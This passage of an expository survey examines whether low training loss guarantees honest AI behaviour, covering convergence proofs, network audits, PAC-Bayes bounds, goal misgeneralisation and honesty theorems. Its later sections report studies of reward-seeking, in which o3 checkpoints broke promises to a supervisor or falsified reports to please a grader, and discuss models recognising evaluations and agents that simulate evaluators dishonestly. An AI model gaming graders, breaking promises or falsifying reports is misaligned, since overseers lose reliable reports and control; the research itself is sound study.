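Akiyama's convergence theorem covers networks of any depth and allows the weights to move substantially. It applies to block coordinate descent, a different training method that changes one group of variables while holding the others fixed.

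The method gives every hidden layer a target for each training example. The objective adds the error of the final output to the differences between each layer's output and its target. Training works backwards from the output layer, adjusting each layer's weights and then changing the targets of the layer below so that the current layer can produce the right output. If the total reaches zero, every layer matches its targets and the assembled network fits the data exactly.

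Akiyama proves that the total can be made arbitrarily small. The number of gradient computations needed is proportional to the number of examples and the depth, and grows only with the square of the logarithm of the required precision, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

The proof requires an activation function whose slope never falls below some positive number. Such a function can be inverted, so each layer's target determines what its input should be. ReLU doesn't meet this requirement because it maps every negative number to zero. For ReLU networks, Akiyama adds skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, and keeps the targets nonnegative.

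The most restrictive assumption is that there are no more training examples than input features and that no example is a weighted sum of the others. Under those conditions, linear regression can also fit any set of answers exactly. The theorem therefore shows that a particular method can train a deep network to zero loss on data that a single linear layer could fit.

The experiments satisfy this assumption. They train networks with four hidden layers of 30 neurons on 500 synthetic examples of 600 features each. A language model's training text has far more examples than input features. For such data, Akiyama expects an error to remain at the first layer, and this error is small only if the inputs nearly satisfy the assumption.

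*A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that most earlier proofs of fast convergence make similarly strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide layers, infinitely small steps or special starting weights. None of these theorems covers a large language model trained in the usual way.

### Challenging a trained network

In their August 2026 paper, Yeganegi and colleagues instead start with a network that someone has already trained, by any method, and try to build a better one. An auditor fixes the architecture, data and objective, and announces in advance a set of challenges, each of which produces a complete alternative network. For example, one challenge might solve for the best output layer with the other layers fixed, and another might retrain a single block. The auditor then computes each alternative's loss on the same data. Only the loss of the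 whole network counts, because a block that has improved on its own may work badly with the rest.

If another network has a lower loss than the trained one, training missed the minimum by at least the difference. Yeganegi and colleagues tested this on networks that remove noise from images, trained with different numerical precisions. The challenges found almost nothing to improve in the 8-bit and 32-bit networks, but the median improvement with 4-bit numbers was 38.5%. Adopting the better networks also improved image quality outside the training data in all nine low-precision runs. In a follow-up with five runs at each of three low precisions, ordinary further training was enough for every 4-bit network to pass the audit. It was enough for only one of the five networks with 2-bit weights, but all five passed when training alternated between the output layer and the rest of the network. In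 the main study, the challenges and repairs took 0.60 hours on an A100 chip, longer than the 0.54 hours for training.

If no challenge improves the network, the network may be good or the challenges may be weak. Suppose a network's errors on two training outputs are e₁ and e₂, and its loss is (e₁² + e₂²)/4. One challenge can reduce e₁ to zero without changing e₂, and another can do the reverse. The better of the two removes at least half of the loss, so if neither lowers the loss by more than 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02. With only the first challenge, a network with e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 5 would pass, although its loss is 6.25.

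Yeganegi and colleagues call this requirement coverage. For squared error, they calculate a coefficient c such that the best challenge must remove at least a share c of the loss, whatever the pattern of errors. (In the example, c is one half.) If the largest improvement found is I, then

J − J* ≤ J ≤ I/c

If some pattern of errors is beyond the reach of every challenge, c is zero and passing proves nothing about the global minimum.

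They tested the bound on a version of ResNet-18 that learned to copy the outputs of a teacher network. The student could match the teacher exactly, so the lowest possible loss is known to be zero. The audit used 24 photographs with ten outputs each, which gives 240 independent directions for the errors. Each of eight challenges adjusted some of the numbers that scale the network's internal channels, and together the challenges covered all 240 directions.

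The coefficient for the worst possible pattern of errors gave bounds 480 to 6,449 times the true gap. A second coefficient, calculated for the errors the network actually made, brought the bounds to within factors of 1.74 to 3.02:

| Training epoch | True gap | Largest improvement found | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6 | 1.89 | 168 |
| 5 | 16.8 | 3.68 | 38.4 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 3.23 | 20.4 |
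| 20 | 6.48 | 1.78 | 11.3 |
| 40 | 2.96 | 0.635 | 5.83 |

This is a good test of the method, but the bound isn't needed here. When the minimum is zero, the gap equals the loss, which the auditor has already computed. Even when the minimum is unknown, the loss is a tighter upper limit on the gap than I/c, because squared error can't be negative.

A coverage bound becomes useful when the minimum is well above zero, as it was for the forecaster that could not match two different thermometer readings. Yeganegi and colleagues have a second theorem for this case, which separates the errors the network could still remove from those it can't. The separation is exact for a linear output layer but needs an additional argument for a nonlinear network.

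This theorem was tested on the output layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, where the lowest possible loss was 0.026. Eight challenges that each adjusted a group of weights gave a bound about 21,000 times the true gap. With twelve challenges designed for good coverage, the bound was a median of 4.78 times the true gap, and never more than 6.06 times. The true gap could be calculated because ordinary least squares finds the best output layer exactly.

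The convex theory gives a more direct way to certify that training came close to the minimum. Yeganegi and colleagues freeze a network and add a small trainable ReLU network with one hidden layer. The convex problem gives a lower limit on the best loss this addition can achieve, and each trained version gives an upper limit. In one example the two limits differed by less than a millionth, which proves that the trained addition was nearly optimal without anyone needing to know the minimum beforehand. But the example used data of rank two, for which the activation patterns are easy to list, and the proof doesn't cover the frozen part.

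### Endless improvement that ends in the wrong place

Without coverage, repeated challenges may never lead to the global minimum. Yeganegi and colleagues construct an example of this failure with only two ReLU neurons.

In one version, the four training examples have correct outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 2. The first neuron is on for the first three examples and off for the last, and the second neuron is off for all four. Since ReLU has zero slope when it is off, gradient descent never changes the second neuron, and it never switches the first one on for the last example. The network therefore always outputs 0 for the last example instead of 2. This error alone keeps the loss above 0.5, although the second neuron could fit that example and bring the loss to zero.

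In each challenge, the auditor keeps the hidden neurons fixed and solves exactly for the best output layer. Suppose the loss starts at 1 and the first challenge produces a network with a loss of 0.714. Ordinary training continues until it reaches that loss, and the auditor repeats the challenge, which now gives 0.636. The next values are 0.600 and 0.579. Each challenge has an exact solution that is a real network, and training reaches each new target. The process can continue forever, but the loss only approaches 0.5.

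The challenge changes only the output layer, so it can't switch the second neuron on. The network lacks the on-off pattern it needs, as in Wang and colleagues' account of stuck networks. A challenge that restarted the second neuron with new weights could solve the problem. The missing challenge is obvious in a network with two neurons, but an auditor of a large model would need a proof that no challenge is missing.

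### What an approximate minimum is worth

Even if developers proved that a network was close to the minimum, they could not simply apply the theorem that only honest predictions reach the exact minimum. The objective is an average, so it can be near its minimum even when a few errors are large.

Suppose the objective is the Predictor's average extra loss compared with the posterior. In LawZero's toxin example, the probability of harm was 30%. If that is the posterior's answer and the Predictor reports 0.1%, its extra loss on that question is 1.46. With a million equally weighted questions and an average extra loss of 0.001, about 680 answers could be as wrong as that one if all the others were honest. At the exact minimum, no answers are that wrong. Ruling out even one would require an average below about 0.0000015.

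Convergence theorems compare a network with the best setting of its own weights, but an honesty theorem depends on the network's distance from the posterior. A network too small to represent the posterior could reach its global minimum and still give dishonest answers. Bengio and colleagues require J to be zero at the posterior, so the value of J already measures the network's distance from it. If engineers could compute such a J, they would know this distance without a convergence theorem.

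But computing this J would require the posterior probabilities. Developers can compute the ordinary logarithmic loss on recorded outcomes, but as in the rain example, its minimum isn't zero. If a system's average loss is 0.65, its developers can't tell from that number alone how much comes from bad forecasts and how much from uncertain weather.

Optimisation matters especially for Bengio and colleagues because they define both accuracy and safety relative to the posterior. They write that the usual problem of generalising from training to deployment "is turned into an optimization question". Their bound on dangerous Predictors doesn't require an exact minimum, but it is useful only if such Predictors are rare. A proof that training had reached a low enough loss could replace part of the assumption that they are rare. In the toxin example, no Predictor with an average extra loss below 0.0000015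 could make the error, so nobody would have to estimate how rare the error is.

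## Whether low training loss settles behaviour on new inputs

The toxin example averaged the extra loss over a fixed list of a million questions. Users will ask other questions, and nobody can compute an average over every question they might ask. Bengio and colleagues assume that a Predictor close to the posterior in training will also be close to it on users' questions. Statisticians can prove part of this if the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones.

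### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 inputs at random from some source, and her network handles all of them correctly. If the network failed on 0.1% of inputs from that source, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that source is below about 0.1%. This calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or training objective. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, she would need to test about three million inputs without a failure.

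Test inputs must be new to the network. If a tester finds failures, trains the network on them and repeats the same 3,000 tests, a perfect score is only weak evidence of how the network will behave on new inputs.

The test inputs must also come from the same source as the inputs the network will receive in use. For the weather reporter described earlier, the average temperature rose from 10°C in training to 20°C in use. If the temperatures follow bell curves with standard deviations of 5°C and 4°C respectively, readings above 25°C make up 0.13% of the training source and 11% of the readings in use. Only about four of 3,000 tests from the training source would have been that hot. The developer can still limit the possible failure rate if she knows how much the mix of inputs has changed. If no kind of input becomes more than ten times as common, the failure rate stays below 1%. Her test proves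 nothing about kinds of input that never occurred in the original source.

People who look for failures also change where the inputs come from. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes a chatbot reveal dangerous information. A test with 3,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of missing the flaw, but an attacker who tries 50,000 prompts will almost certainly find it.

### Bounds from the training data

A network's performance on its training data is an unreliable test of how it will do on new inputs, because training selects the network for doing well on exactly those data. If 1,024 programs each guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions at random, on average one gets all ten right, but its chance of getting an eleventh right is still 50%. A more reliable test uses examples kept out of training, which leaves fewer to train on when good ones are already scarce.

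A proof can allow for this selection. Take one network, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and measure its error rate on n examples. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error rate is higher than the measured one by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Now give every network h that training could produce a share P(h), fixed in advance, so that the shares add up to no more than 1. If the developer accepts a chance of δP(h) of misjudging network h, solving for ε gives

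true error ≤ measured error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The failure probabilities allowed for each network add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds for all the networks at once, including whichever one training selects. The bound is tighter for networks given a larger share of δ.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea from single networks to probability distributions over networks. The standard version is

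average true error under Q ≤ average measured error under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), the prior P is a distribution over networks that the developer must fix before seeing the data. The posterior Q is a distribution over networks that she may choose afterwards, usually concentrated around the trained network. (Unlike the posterior that Bengio and colleagues use, Q doesn't have to result from updating P.) The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q departs from P. It is zero if the two are the same, and ln(1/P(h)) if Q puts all its probability on a single network h. As before, n is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong.

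For a large network, the KL term is usually enormous. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to write down. If P divides its probability equally among all such networks, KL is about 11 billion. With 10,000 examples, the upper bound on the error rate is then about 745. No error rate can exceed 1, so statisticians call such a bound vacuous. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), classical bounds are often vacuous for modern networks, and so are many PAC-Bayes bounds.

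### The best bounds for language models

Researchers have made the KL term smaller by choosing a better prior or by training fewer parameters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes this progress. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a useful bound for a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits. It applied to a network that draws its weights at random from Q each time it runs, because PAC-Bayes bounds the average error over Q, not the error of any one network. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound at the scale of the language model LLaMA2, but only for a version compressed to 2 bits per weight, so it might not hold for the original.

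Developers who only adapt an existing model can centre the prior on the original model, as *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests. The bound then has to account only for the change. In LoRA, a common adaptation method, developers freeze the model's weights and train a small addition to them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports non-vacuous bounds on the next-token predictions of LoRA-adapted models with 7 to 70 billion weights. It adds that the theorem does not show that every adapted model generalises.

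Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give bounds for the kind of training that now teaches language models to reason. In this training, a program checks each answer, for instance by running the model's code on tests, and rewards the correct ones. Zhu and colleagues give each possible update to the model a share that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. For an update of C bits and m training questions, the gap between measured and true accuracy is then at most about

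√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)]

if the developers sample many answers to each question. With 10,000 questions and δ = 0.05, an update of 100 bits gives a gap of 6 percentage points. An update of more than about 3.6 kilobytes gives a vacuous bound.

An ordinary update is far larger than that. But the bound depends only on the final update, not on how it was found, so Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher model without limiting the size of its update. They then train a student to imitate the teacher by adjusting very few numbers (in the extreme case, one), and round those numbers. On average, the students' updates were 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers', while the students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy. It was also 9%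 to 51% above the model's accuracy before training, which proves that the improvement was not just memorisation of the training questions.

An ordinary test works better for measuring only how accurate the model is. With 3,000 fresh questions, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between measured and true accuracy at 2.2 points with 95% confidence, however large the update. Zhu and colleagues also use a test when the questions in use differ from those in training. Their theorem for that case requires a labelled sample of the new questions and has no term for the size of the update. They leave out environments that change between training and use.

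The score bounded by these theorems need not be the training objective, so developers could prove a limit on the rate of any behaviour they can score. For example, if they had a reliable score for dishonest answers, they could bound the average rate of dishonesty on questions like those in the sample. Even if that average were low, the model could still occasionally tell serious lies.

According to Christensen and colleagues, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, requires more than good average performance. It asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, verification against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour in every intended operating condition, including rare ones. Tests alone cannot meet these requirements, and a vacuous bound would not help an applicant certify a large network. Christensen and colleagues addressed the problem by checking every entry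 of a finite table.

A network that does equally well on old and new inputs may still be unreliable, because the input may not contain the information it needs. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines the reliability ceiling of a task as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove. If a bridge is closed on half of all days and a user asks whether it is open without giving the date, the ceiling is zero, and no model, whatever its size, can do better than a coin toss. Adding that day's traffic notice could raise the ceiling to one. In creative writing, some of the uncertainty depends on the reader's taste, and no added information removes it.

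### Several networks with the same loss

Even perfect results on every input from the training source can leave the behaviour elsewhere undecided. Consider a video game in which a character should run to a coin. A very simple program receives the coin's position c and the position e of the right-hand end of the level, and runs to the point

ac + be

where a and b are weights. In every training level the coin lies at the right-hand end, so c = e and the program runs to (a + b)c. Its error is zero whenever a + b = 1.

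If the coin is at 4 in a level that ends at 10, the program with a = 1 and b = 0 runs to the coin, and the one with a = 0 and b = 1 runs to the end. With a = b = ½ the program stops at 7, and with a = 2 and b = −1 it runs to −2, which is outside the level. All four programs have zero training loss and would pass any number of tests on levels of the original kind, and a PAC-Bayes bound would be correct for each of them.

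This example simplifies a 2022 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing agent with rewards for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation. Image classifiers can fail in a related way. In 2018, Zech and colleagues described a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. This helped because some hospitals see more pneumonia than others.

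In the simple program, one extra training level solves the problem. With the coin at 4 and the end at 10, zero loss requires 4a + 10b = 4 as well as a + b = 1, and only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both. But the designers would think of moving the coin only if they already suspected that the program might be following the end of the level. A language model could be following any of a vast number of cues, and nobody has a list of them.

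### Do learning algorithms prefer the right solution?

The objective doesn't distinguish between solutions with equal loss, but the training algorithm still produces one of them. This makes some researchers more hopeful, because if training favours simple solutions and the intended behaviour is the simplest one that fits the data, developers will usually get what they intended.

For linear models, mathematicians have proved such a preference. In the coin program, the loss has the same slope with respect to both weights on every training level, because c and e are equal there. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them by the same amount, and they end at ½ each. More generally, if a linear model can fit its data, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

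The theorem establishes which minimum training reaches, but at that minimum the program runs to 7, where there is neither a coin nor an end. The minimum reached also depends on the units, even though changing them leaves the game and the correct answers the same. If the programmer records the coin's position in tenths, so that 4 becomes 40, the coin's weight changes ten times as fast as the other one. Gradient descent then ends at weights of about 0.099 and 0.0099, and the program runs to 4.06, almost exactly to the coin.

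Simplicity can also be defined by the length of the shortest description. Zhu and colleagues' bound gives this idea some support, since it guarantees a smaller gap for a shorter update, but it covers only questions from the same source as the training questions. On new kinds of input, favouring shorter rules helps only if the intended rule is the shorter one. "Run right" is shorter than the intended rule, "find the coin and run to it", because it doesn't require recognising a coin.

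A related argument is about flat minima, where the loss hardly rises when the weights change a little. Gradient descent avoids very sharp minima. Near a minimum with curvature k, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηk. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 4, each step shrinks the distance to 0.6 of its previous value. With a curvature of 200, each step multiplies it by −19, so the weights overshoot the minimum and move farther away from it.

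PAC-Bayes gives a reason to expect flat minima to generalise. If the loss stays low throughout a wide region of weights, the distribution Q can spread over that region without raising the measured error, and a wide Q can be closer to the prior. Like every PAC-Bayes argument, this one assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data.

Flatness can also differ between networks that behave identically. The network with two weights in a row, whose loss was (w₁w₂ − 1)², computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) because w₁w₂ = 1 at both points. The largest curvature at these points is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Training with a step size of 0.1 can therefore settle at the first point but not at the second.

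Learning algorithms favour some low-loss solutions over others, and theorems establish some of these biases for simple models. None of these theorems shows that the favoured solution is the one the developers intended. Experiments are needed to determine which goals a large model acquires.

### Pleasing the grader

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a program that runs tests or another AI model, scores its answers. If the grader is good, a model that does what its developers intend gets a high score, but so does a model that works out what the grader will reward and does that. More training examples cannot separate these two goals the way moving the coin separated the two goals in the game, because every training example comes with a score from the grader. Where the grader makes mistakes, the model that follows the grader scores higher.

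Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this behaviour, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026). They used checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

To separate the two goals, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader. For each grader preference, they wrote about 4,600 fictional news articles, memos and papers that treated the preference as an established fact, then trained the model further on them. Stating the preference in the prompt would not have been enough, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

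The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint. They taught one that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, and taught the other the reverse. The preferences had to conflict because a model taught only that the grader likes double quotation marks might use them because it has inferred that users like them too. Suppose the first copy then used double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The 50-point difference would measure how strongly the model favours the grader's preference over users'.

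They repeated this with two other coding style choices and with OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law as other rivals to the grader. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict involved only users, leadership and the law, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions in general.

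In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not complete its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
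|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An evaluator who saw only those results would have thought the model was honest. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

The method itself could be biased. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. They also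 measured a version of the same model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average difference in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

They limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding tasks, where automatic grading is common. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

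Other evidence comes from models' internal representations. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This shows that the representation affected what the model did, but a model can represent a grader without pursuing its approval.

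### What varied training favours

The usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to train on more varied examples, as with the coin, but this may not work for reward-seeking. On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as a way to measure the separate training pressures on each trait. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

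Suppose training consists of 1,000 successful episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a habit that works only there can be rewarded 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be rewarded just ten times. But a strategy of working out what the grader rewards can succeed in every environment, so it could still be rewarded 1,000 times.

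An earlier LessWrong post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments were diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking could be offset by multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

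Variety would therefore remove accidental cues, such as the right-hand end of a level, and favour general strategies over narrow ones. Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, so the prediction does not imply that reward-seeking will prevail. The two strategies receive different rewards only where the grader and the user disagree, and there the model that does what the grader rewards scores higher. The question of whether the best score means a true answer includes how often graders are wrong and what follows if they are people who can be deceived.

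### What developers rely on in practice

No theorem settles how a large model will behave on new inputs, so its developer has to argue from other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument, concluding that undetected severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Its reasons include an analysis of the models' training, an assessment of their behaviour, experience with earlier models, and experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial. The report also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop many of the possible harms.

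Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. This would undermine the simplest statistical guarantee. If a model can distinguish a test from real use, the test inputs do not come from the same source as the real ones, and 3,000 clean results might show only how the model behaves when it detects a test. Anthropic also notes that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

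METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

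Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If confidence rests mainly on limited ability, it should fall as models become more capable, even if their training loss is lower.

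## Whether the best score means a true answer

A network can give false answers even if training reaches the exact minimum and the network performs just as well on every new input. The score measures agreement with labels, and the people or programs that supply the labels can be wrong.

### A convex objective with a false answer at its minimum

For example, a model might judge claims from two numbers, t and e. t is 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. e is 1 if the claim looks plausible to the evaluator who labels the training data, and −1 if it doesn't. The evaluator accepts whatever looks plausible, so the label always equals e. t and e differ on 10% of the claims, because some false claims look plausible and some true ones don't.

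The model computes the score w_t t + w_e e and converts it into a probability that the claim is true, using the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−score)). Training minimises the average logarithmic loss plus a penalty of 0.01(w_t² + w_e²). Let a = w_e + w_t, which is the score in favour of the label when t and e agree, and b = w_e − w_t, which is the score in favour of the label when they differ. Then

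J = 0.9 ln(1 + exp(−a)) + 0.1 ln(1 + exp(−b)) + 0.005(a² + b²)

Every term is convex and the squares are strictly convex, so J has exactly one minimum. Setting the slopes to zero gives a = 3.28 and b = 1.63. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 96% where truth and plausibility agree, but in the 10% of cases where they disagree, it gives the false answer a probability of 84%.

An engineer can certify this result. The penalty makes J curve upwards by at least 0.02 in every direction, so the strong-convexity bound applies. If training stops where the gradient has a length of 0.001, J is at most 0.000025 above its minimum. Strong convexity also puts the weights within 0.001/0.02 = 0.05 of the best ones. Everywhere in that range, the model gives the false answer to a disputed claim a probability above 82%, so a valid certificate proves that the model is wrong.

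If the evaluator had labelled every claim correctly, then at the minimum, the model would give 84% to the true answer instead. The loss surface would have the same shape with the two weights swapped, so nobody could tell from the surface whether the labels were all correct.

Now suppose that truth and plausibility never differ in training. The labels are then all correct, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 97% on every training claim. But the training data no longer constrain b, so the penalty sets it to zero, and the model gives each answer 50% on a later claim where truth and plausibility differ. This tie depends on the units. The model at the minimum gives 92% to the false answer if the programmer records plausibility as ±2 instead of ±1, and 92% to the true answer if she records only truth as ±2.

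### What the developers cannot see

Friedl and colleagues prove general versions of both failures. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, with circles for facts about the world, squares for the AI system's decisions and diamonds for the score. An arrow from one fact to another means the first influences the second, and an arrow from a fact to a decision means the system sees that fact when it decides.

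Friedl and colleagues' diagram of the AI weather reporter has arrows into the answer from the user's question and from three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed). Sunshine influences the measurements, but nobody measures it directly, so it has no arrow into the answer. It has none into the score either, because the developers can't check an answer against something they don't observe. The paper's term for such a variable is "latent".

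A variable can be latent for one party and not for another. Astronomers worked out Neptune's position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, but the planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. An AI system may also get more out of the same data than a person does. For example, a drone and its operator can both receive a laser scanner's readings, while only the drone can work out which objects they describe.

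The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which give the best-scoring answers however the environment changes. Suppose the weather station's wind gauge jams at zero, the agent learns of this, and the score depends on the actual wind. A robustly capable agent then stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from the other measurements. No real system fully meets this standard, so the theorems describe a limit that training might approach.

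### When honest answers are true

Rewarding true answers seems like a good way to get honest ones. Friedl and colleagues imagine a football referee who earns a reward for each decision that an infallible video review finds correct after the match. His best policy is to call whatever he considers most likely. He will then be honest even when he is wrong, which could happen because his linesmen are right only 99% of the time, or because they are perfect but he wrongly believes that they take bribes.

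Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both. The agent's observations must settle the question, meaning that an accurate model of the environment would give one answer a probability of 1. The agent must also be capable enough that its score stays within some small amount δ of the best possible under every change to the environment. The proof relies on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that such an agent's model of the environment can be wrong by at most a constant times δ. The agent's model therefore gives the correct answer a probability of nearly 1. Once that probability exceeds one half, the correct answer is the agent's best guess, and honest answers are exactly the true ones.

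The condition on observations is strict. Temperature, rainfall and wind are rarely enough to tell whether the sun shone, so the theorem doesn't cover most questions of that kind. It also doesn't cover cases where the answer changes the world in ways that affect the score, as the forecast of a bank run did.

Strictly proper scoring rules don't solve this problem either. They give a forecaster a reason to be honest only if it wants a high score and its answers will be scored. Developers want a system that stays honest in use, when nobody scores its answers, so they have to shape its goals.

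### The evaluation simulator

Most developers have no infallible way to review answers, so Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator, a person or a program, sees some of the facts and rewards any answer that matches its own best guess. An agent that always gives the answer this evaluator would accept is an evaluation simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu, who posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021, called it a human simulator. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), they contrasted it with a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents.

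Theorem 5.1 states that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. The proof is that matching the verdict earns the reward and the agent can predict the verdict, so it gives an answer that is improbable under its own model of the world. The disputed claims in the logistic example are learnable mistakes, because e reveals the verdict.

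Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator mislabels a random 10% of claims, the most likely verdict on each claim is still correct, and the honest answer still has the best expected score.

The theorem applies even if the evaluator makes only one learnable mistake, because Friedl and colleagues count an agent as honest only if all its answers are honest. The result is therefore less alarming than it sounds. If an evaluator errs predictably on one training question in a million, answering that question honestly lowers the score by a millionth, and real training, which stops short of the optimum, may never stop the agent from doing so. The danger is greater where predictable mistakes are common, such as on hard questions where people judge an answer by how convincing it sounds.

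### A faultless evaluator is not enough

Developers could restrict training to questions that the evaluator always gets right. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained to classify computer code as correct or incorrect. An engineer labels the training examples without mistakes, but the model is later given code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. A model that predicts whether the code is correct and one that predicts what the engineer would say get identical scores in training, but they give different answers on the new code.

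Lemma 1 states the general problem. Suppose that in every training environment the same behaviour is best for both the right goal and a wrong one, but that in some new environment, whatever is best for the wrong goal is very bad for the right one. Suppose also that training may produce any agent that is optimal in the training environments. An agent that pursues the wrong goal as well as possible everywhere gets a perfect score in training, so training may produce it, even though it will do very badly at the right goal in the new environment. The game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin is an example.

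Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to truth and the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but some elsewhere, and training is indifferent between robustly capable agents, training may produce the evaluation simulator.

The theorem depends mostly on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the algorithm may output either. If the honest agent and the simulator have equal scores, and the developers can rule out neither, it follows almost immediately that they may get the simulator. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, and would hold even if simulators appeared in only one training run in a billion.

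According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour" is certain to produce an honest agent. This is broader than the theorem, because a strategy could score only behaviour and still not be indifferent, if its learning algorithm favours honest solutions. The theorem does establish that perfect labels and perfect performance in training cannot guarantee honesty by themselves, so the guarantee has to come from something that treats the two agents differently.

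### Ways to break the tie

Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could base feedback on the network's internals as well as its answers. There is some evidence that the internals contain useful information. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites a 2022 experiment by Burns and colleagues that found, without using labels, directions in a network's internal activity related to truth. It also cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which models could often estimate whether their own answers were right.

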